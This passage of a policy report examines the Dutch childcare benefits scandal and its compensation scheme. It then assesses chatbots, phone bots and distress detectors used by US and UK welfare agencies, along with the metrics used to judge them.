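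### What the two inquiries found

The 2020 committee questioned ministers and officials under oath. It concluded that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed the tax authority, ministers, Parliament and the administrative courts. Parents had no realistic chance of defending themselves against a group investigation and a rule that ignored their circumstances. The committee also criticised the government for giving Parliament incomplete information. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021.

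The second committee held 40 public hearings in 2023 and looked at social security more widely. It found that some errors had remained in the legislation for almost twenty years because lawmakers would not fix them. MPs had voted for the laws and, like journalists, had pushed for a tougher line on fraud. Budget cuts reduced service to the public, and agencies had to justify fraud work with "business cases" that counted the money it would recover. This rewarded them for finding more fraud, even where there was none. Robodebt's promised savings had created much the same incentive in Australia.

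The committee found that risk-based checks had made certain groups more likely to come under suspicion and had violated their rights to privacy and equal treatment. Legal safeguards existed, but agencies did not apply them, and a better model alone would not have fixed that failure.

The committee criticised the courts especially severely, finding that administrative judges knew of the devastating cases and ignored them. One chapter heading in the Dutch report describes judges as going along easily with the government body and paying too little attention to the consequences for people. The judges said in their defence that they had believed the law left no room for a proportionate result, and that consistent rulings are themselves a form of fairness. But the Council of State found room for proportionate results in 2019, although the law had not changed. In a 2021 review of its own work, the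 Council's administrative division accepted that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long, and it apologised.

The committee recommended moving that division from the Council of State to the ordinary judiciary, creating a right to personal contact with government, and ending the treatment of mistakes as fraud. It warned that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow".

### How the recovery operation works

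The recovery operation is a grievance system for people whom an earlier grievance system had failed. A separate organisation, usually known by its Dutch initials UHT, handles the main claims. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report from the finance ministry, sets out the steps:

1. The parent registers. Registration closed at the end of 2023, with exceptions for people who had a good reason to be late, and 69,577 had registered by the end of 2025.
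2. UHT makes a quick "first test" of whether the parent is a victim. Those who pass receive €30,000.
3. A personal case manager carries out a full assessment, going through each year and listening to the parent's account. If the parent is a victim, the case manager explains what happened and apologises for the state.
4. A parent who disagrees with the result can object and then go to court.
5. A recognised victim whose losses exceed the standard compensation can claim for additional damage.

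Under the standard formula, UHT adds 25% of the sum the parent wrongly lost, for material damage, and €500 for each half-year that the problems lasted, which comes to €8,000 for eight years. Every recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400.

The first test was designed for speed and missed many people. According to the government's written answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), 14,805 parents failed it but were later recognised as victims in UHT's full assessment, about a third of all recognised victims. Another 5,286 applicants gave up after failing the first test, without a full assessment, and some of them were probably victims too.

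An independent panel checks most of UHT's planned rejections. It disagreed in just over 3% of cases in 2025, and UHT says it has always followed the panel's advice. However, UHT upheld 37% of the objections it decided, 21% in full and 16% in part. Nearly half of all completed objections ended without a decision, usually because the parent reached a settlement or withdrew.

### Delay and cost

UHT had finished almost all the full assessments by the end of 2025, as planned, but 8,703 objections were still open. The committee that advises on objections took an average of 21 weeks once it had a complete file. The legal limit for the whole decision is 12 weeks, which can be extended once by six weeks.

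Parents can ask a court to set a deadline when UHT is late. By the end of 2025, courts had done so 17,937 times, and UHT had missed the deadline in 14,083 of those cases (79%). The average time to prepare a file, which can run to more than a thousand pages, fell from 91 days in 2025 to 45 days in early 2026.

The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government has budgeted €11.3 billion in total. A little over €1.7 billion of the money spent was compensation under the €30,000 scheme and the full assessment. The operation also covers debt relief, support from municipalities, and schemes for children and former partners.

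About 60% of recognised victims received exactly the €30,000 minimum, and MPs asked how often this exceeded the real damage. The government gave the amounts paid but did not estimate the overpayment. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) acknowledges that by July 2026 reports in the newspaper NRC about possible overcompensation had raised further questions in Parliament. A flat minimum will overpay some people. But many victims became victims through a demand for old papers, and the minimum spares them from having to prove their losses with papers ten years old.

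### Support for parents in crisis

Compensation takes years, and a parent facing eviction needs help sooner. Municipalities therefore offer what the law calls "broad support" with money, housing, health, family and work. Separate help is available for emotional recovery and for children and young people. UHT and its partners also deal with debts. By March 2026 they had helped 99% of the parents who had debts to public bodies, and 99% of those who had reported private debts had received a decision.

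Parents gave their personal case managers good ratings in surveys. These staff know the file, keep in touch throughout and can explain plainly what went wrong, which the benefits office had failed to do. UHT is reducing their number as the assessments end. In March 2026 it had the equivalent of about 33 full-time case managers left, while many parents still had damage claims ahead of them.

Some parents did not respond at all. UHT rang them at different times of day and sent letters and cards asking them to call. If it still cannot reach a parent, it completes the assessment from the information it has.

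The rules on municipal support have been hard to follow. In October 2026 the government sent Parliament a bill that would set out the steps and time limits more clearly and give parents abroad the same conditions as those in the Netherlands, according to *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026).

When MPs asked how many people had received enough help to get on with their lives, the government said it could not give a number. It surveys satisfaction on one of the routes for additional damage, but elsewhere it counts payments and closed files, which do not show whether a family has recovered.

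### The position in late 2026

The main backlog has moved to claims for additional damage. About 16,000 parents were waiting for a decision, according to the Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026), published on 2 December. In mid-August the benefits office was working on only 2,770 of the claims. Parents could claim through SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien; the government's own MijnHerstel; or an older committee on actual damage. In late September the government added a fourth route, which calculates each loss individually instead of using fixed amounts. Parents may switch to it from SGH or MijnHerstel, though it was still unclear how it would operate.

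Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September that SGH completes about 300 claims a month but needs to complete at least 675 for the government to meet its target for the end of 2027. That target may have softened. In March the government aimed to have compensated every parent by then, but the aim reported in September was to have made an offer to everyone entitled to extra compensation. A parliamentary question, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026), said that claims wait 180 days at SGH before anyone takes them up. In October the cabinet promised to speed up "carefully", and irritated MPs told Palmen that they saw no concrete action (Nieuws.nl, *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*, 2026).

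The courts can do little to speed up decisions. A judge who finds a decision overdue normally orders the office to decide within a set time and to pay a penalty for each day it is late. Because the office could not say how long damage claims take, the Council of State kept to the statutory two weeks, which it knows to be unrealistic, and set the penalty at zero until 3 June 2027. Parents waiting on a damage claim can therefore win in court and still have no means of making the office act. The Council of State reasoned that a penalty would not produce faster decisions and would be counterproductive. A lower court had disagreed in July, and the Council of State conceded that its approach is hard to reconcile with parents' right to effective legal protection.

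Parents have had more success in getting explanations. One woman applied for the payment meant for people wrongly labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence, and the office refused because it found no such label in its systems. She argued that she had no way to check this. On 25 November 2026 the Council of State ruled that saying no label was found is not enough, and that if the file contains no trace of a payment plan, the office must show which systems it searched and how. The Council gave the office ten weeks to investigate and make a new decision.

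## Deciding what a chatbot or phone bot may handle

An Australian with a false debt, or a Dutch parent who did not know which document was missing, needed someone who could open the file and correct it. An agency that uses a chatbot or phone bot to answer people first must decide who gets through to such a person, and how quickly. It can sort the reasons for contact into those the bot may handle alone, those it may only route to the right team, and those that must go straight to a person.

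Routing puts the caller in the ordinary queue, though the software may first record their name and reason for calling. When a contact must go straight to a person, the software moves the caller ahead of that queue without offering a web link or asking any more questions.

### Sorting contacts by the cost of a mistake

In deciding what a bot may handle, how much a wrong answer would harm the caller matters more than the topic of the question. "When is my next payment?" is a simple question from someone planning a shopping trip but an urgent one from someone whose payment did not arrive. Wrong opening hours cost the caller a bus fare, while a caller who is told that a false debt is correct may repay money they never owed. It also matters whether the caller disputes the agency's records, because software that reads those records can only repeat them.

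| Reason for contact | What the software may do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours, forms, general rules | Finish | The answer is the same for everyone, and the caller can check it on a public page |
| Next payment date, progress of a claim, proof of benefit | Finish, after an identity check | The file holds the answer and the caller does not want to change anything |
| Instalments on a debt that the caller accepts and can afford | Finish, with an offer of staff | The terms are standard, but some people accept debts they do not owe |
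| New address or bank details | Route | A mistake or a fraud could send the money to someone else |
| Effect of a new job, partner or home on a benefit | Route | The answer depends on facts that the caller may not think to mention |
| Complaint | Route | It may contain a challenge to a decision, as Rosa's did |
| A request that the software cannot classify after one retry | Route | Further questions will mostly tire the caller |
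| A debt that the caller disputes, does not understand or cannot pay | Straight to a person | The error may be in the records that the software reads |
| Stopped or missing payment | Straight to a person | The caller may have no money for food or rent |
| Bereavement | Straight to a person | The caller may be grieving, and several benefits may change at once |
| Disputed identity or a failed identity check | Straight to a person | The caller cannot use any service that depends on passing the check |
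| Any mention of harm to the caller or someone else | Straight to a person, at once | The caller may be at acute risk |

Instalment plans are the best case for letting software handle debts. Since June 2022 the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, has had a voice bot that checks a caller's identity and lets them set up and manage a payment plan, according to *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the agency's inspector general (TIGTA). Some people would rather arrange this with a machine than discuss their finances with a stranger. But many Robodebt recipients confirmed an income total without knowing how the software would use it. A bot should explain how the agency calculated the debt and ask whether the caller agrees with it before offering instalments.

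A call can also change category partway through. Someone who begins by asking for a payment date may add that there is no food in the house, so the rules in the last rows have to apply throughout the call. These rules depend on the software detecting distress in what people say, which is much harder than detecting a change of address.

### The US Social Security phone bot

The Social Security Administration pays retirement, disability and other benefits to about 74 million Americans. In April 2025 it put an AI phone bot on its national helpline. The bot asks callers how it can help and tries to answer. Callers with more complicated problems can try to get past it by saying "agent", according to *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* by AARP, the American association for older people.

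SSA had tested a similar bot under President Biden but held it back. Marcela Escobar-Alava, its chief information officer at the time, told KFF Health News (*Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*) that her team first wanted to clean up the underlying policy and regulation data to make the bot's answers accurate and consistent. She and other former officials said the new leadership launched the bot and planned to fix it later. SSA did not answer KFF's questions, so this account comes only from former officials.

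Many early complaints were consistent with the bot's limited range of answers. It could answer 74 frequently asked questions, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). John McGing, a former SSA employee, called on behalf of his son to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later take back. The bot gave him stock answers to other questions. Pressing keys did nothing, and he reached a person only when the bot malfunctioned.

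AARP called the line about 25 times and found that the bot sometimes confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate benefit for people with little money. On one call, AARP asked twice how to estimate a benefit. The bot first recommended the website in general terms. The second time, it described online applications and then mentioned that people applying for survivors' or death benefits should say "agent". So SSA had decided that bereaved callers needed staff, but at least on that call, the bot gave the instruction at the end of an answer about something else.

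Kristen Dama, a legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia, described a client who rang to ask whether the agency had processed a challenge to a disability overpayment. The bot talked about a railroad retirement program and domestic partnerships instead. It cut off other clients because it had classed their questions as answered. Dama said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch, but she still objected that many of her clients have mental health or cognitive problems and need a trained person to help them work out what to ask.

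Some callers could not reach staff by any route. Dolores Taylor, who is 84 and lives in a remote part of Alaska, had closed her old bank account, and SSA had paused her payments. She repeatedly rang her local office and the national line without reaching anyone, and she says a callback she requested never came. The website locked her out because it did not recognise her middle initial. The nearest office that could help was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. A senator's office eventually resolved the problem. SSA has since announced that new phone technology nearly doubled the answer rate at its Alaska field offices and that it has sent mobile teams to remote areas, but it did not give the original answer rate (Newsroom America's *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska* (2026)).

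In July 2025 SSA said the bot was handling nearly 41% of calls. The inspector general's figures for fiscal 2025, which ended that September, cover all automated phone services. Of about 94 million calls, automation handled 37% and staff handled 35%. In another 25%, the caller gave up or SSA never made the callback, and the remaining 3% got a busy signal. SSA counts calls handled by automation or staff as "served", and automation handled just over half of those.

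### How SSA counts waiting time

The Social Security Administration says its average speed of answer fell to 5.6 minutes in fiscal 2026, from 28 minutes two years earlier. It also says automation handled 40% of calls and no caller got a busy signal in the last six months of the year (Newsroom America, *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026).

The inspector general had examined the same measure the year before, at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. When the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the system offers to call the person back. If the caller accepts the first offer, SSA records a wait of zero, however long the callback takes. In fiscal 2025, staff answered 9.3 million callers who had stayed on the line and called back 23.8 million others. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG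 report* (2025) gives the average time on hold for the first group as 59 minutes. The second group waited about 109 minutes for their callbacks. The effect of the zeros is easy to work out:

- With callbacks counted as zero, the average is (9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) ÷ 33.1, or about 17 minutes. SSA published 15.9.
- With callbacks counted in full, it is (9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 109) ÷ 33.1, or about 95 minutes.

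Most callers chose to wait for a callback, which is easier than staying on the line for an hour. But a person in a crisis may not be able to answer when the call comes, and the system stops after three attempts. SSA also cancels any callbacks it has not made by the end of the day, so those people have to call again. The waiting times exclude them and the callers who hung up.

The auditors found that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved, and SSA's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) emphasized both findings. Between January and September 2025, the average time on hold fell from 1 hour 40 minutes to 19 minutes, and the wait for a callback fell from about two and a half hours to one hour. But the commissioner, Frank Bisignano, had used "average speed of answer" and "wait time" interchangeably. If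 SSA still counts callbacks as zero minutes, the 5.6 minutes for 2026 is not a typical wait either.

The bot also does not account for all of the helpline's improvement. It had been running since April when, in July 2025, SSA began assigning about 1,000 field office employees to the helpline each day, and the average speed of answer dropped from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in a month. ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) reports that critics attribute the agency's gains to temporary staffing shifts, greater reliance on online services and workforce reductions, which they say move the bottlenecks around without solving the staffing problems. The auditors did not examine what happened in the field offices those employees came from.

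### GOV.UK Chat

The British government has given its main chatbot a smaller job. GOV.UK Chat answers questions from guidance on the government's website and cannot see anyone's file. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built it on Anthropic's Claude models. A record published by DSIT, the science and technology ministry, in October 2025 and GDS's engineering account, GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), describe the process:

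1. The program rejects any question that contains an email address, phone number or card number, and tells the user why.
2. Another check blocks attempts to trick the model into misbehaving ("jailbreaks").
3. A language model sorts the remaining questions into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that the guidance can answer.
4. For the last type, a search finds passages with a similar meaning, and the model writes an answer with links to the pages it used.
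5. A final check looks for problems in the answer, including personal data, political rhetoric and advice on anything illegal, as set out in the developers' notes, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* (2026). The user sees only answers that pass.

In two pilots of GOV.UK Chat, more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, and the chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). If the 90% applies to the questions it answers, about 79 of every 100 questions within its scope get an accurate answer. The marking was strict, and many of the "inaccurate" answers were incomplete rather than false, but in benefits law the missing part may be a deadline. GDS also reported that 73% of app users surveyed found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied, though the app study analysed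 only 45 survey responses.

The chatbot asks the user to clarify ambiguous questions and gives a partial answer if the guidance covers only part of a question. It declines to give advice. GDS considers a refusal better than a misleading answer. This is right for benefits, because someone who never applies after a chatbot wrongly implies they don't qualify has no decision to appeal. In Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot*, Amnesty International UK raised the concern that people could be discouraged from claiming.

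Sensitive questions are a weaker point. DSIT's record lists two risks, jailbreaks and inaccurate answers. Distressed users face another, because an accurate summary of the rules may be the wrong response to someone who has just lost their income. The privacy check could make things worse, since a user who types "please ring me" and a phone number will get a message about personal data.

The chatbot cannot transfer anyone to staff. Some people in the pilots wanted an adviser who could see their records, and GDS says it is working on this for the longer term. Comments under the launch announcement, GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), show this demand. One reader asked for help with a visa account that would not link, and another asked whose photograph to attach to a citizenship form.

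GDS released the chatbot quietly in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. In the launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), the government cited research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. It also promised to keep its helplines open. The government still labels the tool experimental in its official guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), and asks users to check the linked pages.

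GOV.UK Chat mostly stays within the first row of the table, where software is safest. The danger is that someone with a problem from a lower row will ask a general question. For example, someone whose payment has stopped may ask how Universal Credit works and get a good answer that doesn't address the stopped payment.

### DWP's call-routing system

In December 2025 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions published a record of its Conversational Platform, which takes about 1 million calls a month. The system asks callers why they are ringing, converts their speech to text and matches the words to a list of reasons. Depending on the reason, it directs the caller to GOV.UK, helps them log in to their account, gives simple information such as the next payment date, or transfers them to staff.

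The department openly describes call deflection, which means moving a caller to another channel, as "the most effective way to reduce costs". It reports a 9% increase in deflection, 97% success in recognising speech and a 21% improvement in sending calls to the right team first time. Better routing helps callers as well as the department, but none of these figures measures whether deflected callers solved their problems.

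If the 97% applies to calls, the software fails to recognise about 30,000 callers a month. People who are crying, ill or speaking a second language are probably over-represented among them. DWP built its list of reasons from 80,000 caller statements from a single week. A week of calls will include many changes of address but relatively few bereavements or threats of self-harm, so designers need to write separate rules for rare and serious calls instead of relying on how often they occur.

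DWP's listed risks are that the software mishears a caller and then gives the wrong information or chooses the wrong team. DWP deals with these by reviewing what callers said and adjusting the software. It also says callers can ask for a person, which helps those who know they can. A call can still end badly when the software understands the caller correctly, for example if it directs someone with no internet access to a website.

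### People without a suitable phone

GOV.UK Chat requires a GOV.UK One Login account and a smartphone running iOS 16 or later, or Android 10 or later. Big Issue reported at launch that it supported only English. Josephine McCartney, who runs the children's charity The Childhood Trust, pointed out that some people in poverty have no mobile phone, and that people who speak English as a second language often need extra help with benefits. Lizzie Cho, of the London charity Nova New Opportunities, expected the tool to help confident readers who already trust the system but exclude many of the people in most urgent need.

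When asked about people without smartphones, GDS replied that the same information is on its website and that it plans to explore a web version of the chatbot. GDS is also working on ways to help people with little AI experience ask their first question, according to its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). But Nova's clients also worry that an agency will use what they type against them, and a web version would not change that. Nova runs workshops where staff sit with people and show them how an app works.

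An optional chatbot does little harm to people who cannot use it, as long as the phone line stays as good as before. It does harm them if the agency relies on the chatbot and cuts phone staff. Even people with good phones may suddenly need the phone line. At the end of November 2026, DWP suffered a cyber-attack that the prime minister said AI tools had enabled (Constantin, 2026, *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*). Claimants lost access to their online accounts for days, and 600 civil servants moved to the phones, according to *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (Bureau of AI, 2026).

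### Why the containment rate misleads

The containment rate is the share of contacts that never reach staff. It is easy to collect because the phone system already records where each call ended, and it tracks the saving in staff time, but it also counts callers who give up as successes.

The containment rate, the share of calls that end without reaching staff, can even rise because the bot is failing. Suppose Rosa rings about her debt on Monday and gives up on the bot, does the same on Tuesday, and reaches staff on Wednesday. Two of her three calls ended without staff, so the containment rate is 67%. If the bot had transferred her on Monday, the rate would have been zero and she would have had her answer two days sooner.

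DWP's record similarly doesn't show why callers hang up. The department says its software makes no decisions, because after hearing about other channels "the customer makes a decision to end the call", but some of those customers have what they need while others have run out of patience or phone credit. SSA's measure is somewhat stricter. Between May and September 2025, it classed 3.8 million calls as abandoned because the caller hung up on the automated system before giving a response or completing a task. But a caller who got an irrelevant answer and then hung up could still count as served.

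The IRS has had the same trouble with live chat, in which staff exchange messages with taxpayers who have first used a chatbot. Staff close each chat with a code, and one code, "resolved or deflected", covers both people who got an answer and people sent to another part of the agency. TIGTA counted 46% of chats in 2023 and 2024 as resolved. The IRS excludes people who quit before reaching staff, which would raise the figure to 58%. The data are also poor. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allows three. The IRS made live chat permanent in June 2025 without setting any performance measures for it.

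For 2023, the IRS reported a "level of service" of 75% to Congress, but employees had answered only 29% of calls, according to The Hill's *IRS phone service is falling behind*. The official measure excluded callers who went to a bot or hung up.

### Better measures

**Repeat contact within seven days** is the share of people who get in touch again about the same problem within a week. It would have picked up Rosa on Tuesday. The agency has to link calls, online messages and office visits. Otherwise, a caller who gives up on the phone and goes to the office will look like a success. Seven days is too short to catch some mistakes. A person with a monthly benefit may not discover a wrong answer until the next payday, so a second count at about five weeks is useful.

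Whether a contact solved the person's problem is hard to measure because it takes follow-up. In SSA's survey, 87% of respondents said their issue was resolved on the first contact, but SSA offers the survey only to callers who spoke to an employee. The IRS asks people who used its bots whether they were satisfied and whether the bot helped. *MSP #3*, by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, replied that satisfaction surveys do not explain why a contact failed and called for a measure of whether the agency resolved the issue. It also suggested inviting callers to join a survey at the start of the call, so that people whose calls drop can still take part. An agency can check survey answers against a sample of files, since a caller may hang up satisfied with wrong information.

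The agency should measure **time to a human** from the first request for a person until a person speaks, including time spent waiting for callbacks. It should report separately the people who never got through. An average hides the worst cases, so the agency should also publish the median and the wait that the slowest tenth of callers exceed. SSA told its auditors that it had no median and did not record whether callbacks came within the time it had estimated.

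Agencies should break these figures down by reason for contact. A bot that answers questions about payment dates well and questions about stopped payments badly can have an excellent overall score, because far more people ask about dates.

### Bot first, staff first or the caller's choice

Call volume is the best argument for starting with a bot. SSA's staff handled 33 million calls in fiscal 2025, with an average of about 4,500 people available for the helpline. To handle the 35 million automated calls at the same rate, SSA would have needed about 4,800 more people. That estimate is probably too high, since simple calls are shorter, but no realistic budget would cover even half that number. A bot also works at night, and when it takes the simple questions, people with difficult ones should wait less. These benefits depend on whether the bot quickly transfers callers to staff when it cannot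 help.

Having staff answer first suits callers who cannot say what they need, like many of Dama's clients, because an employee can notice that a question about a form is really about an eviction. It also suits phone lines such as those for bereavement or debt, where most calls fall in the lower half of the table and a bot would transfer nearly everyone anyway. On a general line, it would probably create a long queue, with people in distress waiting behind people asking about opening hours.

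In a third design, callers hear at the outset how long the wait for staff is and choose between waiting, a callback and the bot. People usually know whether their problem is simple, and those who choose the bot have a reason to give it a chance. But a confused or panicking caller may choose badly, and many people will ask for staff out of habit if earlier bots have wasted their time.

The published figures do not show which is best, since each agency reports on its own system and measures it differently. For a general helpline, the caller's choice seems the safest default, provided that callers can ask for a person at any point and the contacts in the lower rows skip the bot. Letters that demand money or stop a payment should carry a separate number that staff answer first. Robodebt's managers left this number off, although they knew when the letters would go out and roughly how many people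 would ring. Any agency sending such letters knows this too, so it can have staff ready.

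## Detecting distress and testing the detector

Rules that send distressed callers straight to a person work only if the agency recognizes the distress. An employee may hear it in a conversation. For a bot, a mailroom or an online account, the agency needs a detector, software that examines messages, calls or files and flags people who may need help. A detector can miss someone at acute risk or flag someone who is fine, and the agency has to decide how often it will accept each error.

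### What people say and write

Software detects distress best when people say outright that they want to die or that they have no food. Britain's DWP has tested a system that transcribes phone calls and flags those that suggest a risk, which a specialist team then reviews. DWP's *Advanced Customer Support* (2025) reports that the test system covers around 40% of calls and that staff escalated 707 cases from it in the year to March 2024. It does not report how many calls the system flagged or missed.

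Other people hint at suicidal thoughts and then take it back. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared interviews by a language model with interviews by clinicians. In one of the model's interviews, it asked about self-harm, and the patient replied that they got tired of everything sometimes but were not going to do anything. The model then asked about concentration. In six of ten interviews, it changed the subject without acknowledging the disclosure. A clinician who got a similar answer stayed with the subject for six turns. The model's weakness was in following up, since it raised the concern more often than the clinicians did (in nine of ten interviews, against three of six).

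The reader of a letter or online message cannot ask a follow-up question on the spot. People may also write guardedly to an agency that controls their income.

### Voice

Crying, long pauses and a flat tone can reveal distress that a transcript leaves out. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies that separated high-risk from low-risk callers by sound, one on an Australian telehealth service and one on a Chinese hotline. Another study of a Chinese hotline used pitch and other features to analyse callers' emotions. Most callers to a benefits line want something routine, so error rates from a hotline would not apply there. A stroke, a hearing impairment or a bad line can also change how someone sounds, and a person at acute risk may sound calm.

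Software that labels emotions can also make different mistakes with different groups. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion detection on tweets, using labels from African American annotators fluent in African American Vernacular English. The models wrongly detected anger in that dialect more than twice as often as in general American English. The study covered only writing, but a voice system trained on the judgements of people unfamiliar with a dialect could have the same fault. If an agency warns callers labelled angry or shortens their calls, people in distress could get worse service because of how they speak.

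EU law treats emotion recognition from voice more strictly than ordinary text analysis. Even where it is legal, its results are better used to prompt an employee to ask how the caller is than to decide who gets help.

### Repeat calls, abandoned forms and silence

Someone who rings four times in a week, or gives up on the same page of a form three times, may be in crisis or may be struggling with a badly designed service. A call from a member of staff would help in both cases, so the agency can act without knowing which it is. But these signals appear only if the person keeps trying.

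Silence after a debt letter is harder to interpret, because the recipient may have moved, be in hospital or be too frightened to open the envelope. DWP worked with the Ministry of Justice to find out why people leaving prison, who urgently need money, had trouble contacting it. The reasons included homelessness, having no phone, poor digital skills, mental illness and addiction.

Robodebt's software averaged the income of people who did not reply. An agency should instead treat silence as a possible sign of crisis. It can check the address, try another channel and, if that fails, send someone to visit. It should keep paying the person in the meantime. British disability benefits have a partial version of this, which protects only people whose need somebody has already recorded. According to the Independent Case Examiner, who reviews complaints about DWP, staff should mark the files of people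 who need extra support so that colleagues know to take steps such as processing the case even if the person makes no contact.

### Records

An agency's files may show a bereavement, a serious illness, an eviction or a recent release from prison. These records can reveal a need that the person never mentions, but they are often out of date and do not show how the person is coping.

DWP is exploring whether it could use its existing data to predict who needs extra help, by looking for people who resemble those its specialist staff have already supported. It says this work is in its very early days. A model trained this way will tend to find people like the ones staff already notice. If staff rarely heard from people who speak little English, for example, the model would have few examples of them to learn from.

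### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

Three measures describe how well a detector works:

- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of people at acute risk whom the detector flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of people not at acute risk whom it leaves unflagged.
- **Positive predictive value**, also called precision, is the share of flags that are correct.

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 contacts a month, 500 of them from people at acute risk, and its detector has a sensitivity of 90%. The table shows the results at two levels of specificity.

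| | 97% specificity | 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| At acute risk and flagged | 450 | 450 |
| At acute risk and missed | 50 | 50 |
| False alarms | 2,985 | 995 |
| All flags | 3,435 | 1,445 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 13% | 31% |

A 3% error rate among the 99,500 contacts who are not at acute risk produces 2,985 false alarms, more than six for each correct flag. Raising specificity from 97% to 99% removes two-thirds of them.

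The table holds sensitivity at 90%, which usually requires a better detector. An agency that only makes its existing detector stricter will miss more people. If sensitivity fell to 75%, the detector would find 375 people and miss 125.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common acute risk is in the test data. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.8% for suicide risk in text conversations, and 87.5% of the flags were correct. Based on the study's error counts, about one in seven test conversations involved suicide risk, compared with one in 200 in the invented agency. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the filter would produce about 2,190 false alarms there, and only about 18% of its flags would be correct.

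Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector classifies correctly, can be even more misleading. In the example, a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.5% accurate. One of the models that Ma and colleagues tried on real calls to a Lebanese crisis line classified every call as not high-risk. It missed every high-risk call but was still 70% accurate, because 70% of the calls were not high-risk.

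### Setting the threshold

Most detectors give each contact a score, and the agency chooses the threshold above which it flags someone. The threshold should depend on what happens to the person after a flag.

Let *p* be the probability that a person is at acute risk, *B* the good that a response does for someone who is, and *C* the harm it does to someone who isn't. A response does more good than harm on average when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*). Two invented cases show how much this matters:

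- An employee rings to ask whether the person is all right. If the benefit to someone at risk is 99 times the annoyance to someone who isn't, the agency should ring anyone whose risk is above 1%.
- Police officers come to the door. If the benefit is only four times the harm of a mistaken visit, the risk should be above 20%.

Nobody can measure *B* and *C* precisely, and the formula assumes that one in 100 people with a score of 1% is actually at risk. But to use it, the agency must consider the harm to people who are wrongly flagged. If a flag stops a payment "for safety", this may harm even people who are at risk, in which case no threshold would justify it.

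Researchers on AI and mental health differ on how much false alarms matter. *aipsy-judge* (2026) treats them as minor because each only requires a human to take a second look. That is reasonable if an employee reads the message and the sender never learns it was flagged. But *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 conversations with an AI therapist, includes instructions for a checking model that describe a mistaken flag as "jarring and distressing" for the user.

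An agency can therefore set a low threshold for passing a message to an employee, who then decides on any further step. Software should not send the police to someone's home on its own.

### Universal Credit messages

Universal Credit claimants write to their case managers in an online journal. DWP screens about 2 million of these messages a month for signs that someone may come to harm. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, published in October 2025, describes a fairly simple program. It searches each message for particular words and phrases, gives each one a weight and combines the weights into a probability. If the probability is above a threshold, the message appears in red on the case manager's screen. Case managers can remove the flag or add one themselves, and they still review all the other messages.

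In 2024 the program's precision was 15.3% and its recall was 79.7%. It raised between five and six false alarms for each correct flag, much as in the invented example, and missed about one urgent message in five. DWP says low precision is expected for such a rare outcome. A false alarm here takes some of the case manager's time and has very little effect on the claimant, so it makes sense to accept many of them.

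The recall figure may be too high. DWP trained the program on about 54,000 messages that specialist staff had marked as urgent and 5.4 million that they had not. But the staff read only messages containing certain key words, so an urgent message without those words went into the data as non-urgent. If DWP measured recall with labels made the same way, the figure leaves out urgent messages without the key words, which software is most likely to miss.

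The program also discards emojis, punctuation and very rare words. Misspelt words are often rare, so this step may remove evidence from people who write with difficulty. DWP acknowledges that unusual spelling could cause errors and relies on staff eventually reading every message.

Under the previous process, staff added flags by hand, which took over 24 hours. The software flags messages sooner, but this helps claimants only if staff see the flags promptly. Case managers check their screens only "periodically", and DWP has not published how long they take to respond.

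### Letters to DWP

DWP also receives letters that fit none of its standard forms, which it calls "whitemail". Its internal reviews of serious cases had found that it needed to identify urgent letters more quickly. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, published in November 2025, explains how software now screens about 25,000 documents a day:

1. A program converts the scanned page, including handwriting, into text and removes personal details.
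2. A language model called BART compares the text with eight themes, such as financial hardship, domestic abuse and suicide.
3. Letters that match a theme go on a daily list, with a reference number that lets authorised staff find the original.
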